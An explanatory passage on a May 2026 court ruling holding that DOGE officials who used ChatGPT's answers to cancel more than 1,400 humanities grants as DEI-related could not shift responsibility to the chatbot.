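A May 2026 ruling deals with officials who blame a chatbot. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. DOGE then used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. ChatGPT had flagged one of them, for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, because the event had affected Black civil rights.

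The government argued that the ChatGPT exchanges had merely provided context for its decisions. The court rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. It held that canceling the grants violated free speech and equal protection. The ruling concerns grants and constitutional rights, so it does not decide how courts should review an AI-drafted regulation. But a judge could use the same reasoning against an agency that blames Gemini for a faulty rule.

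The people challenging the cancellations also had unusually good evidence, because they could show the court the prompt and ChatGPT's answers.
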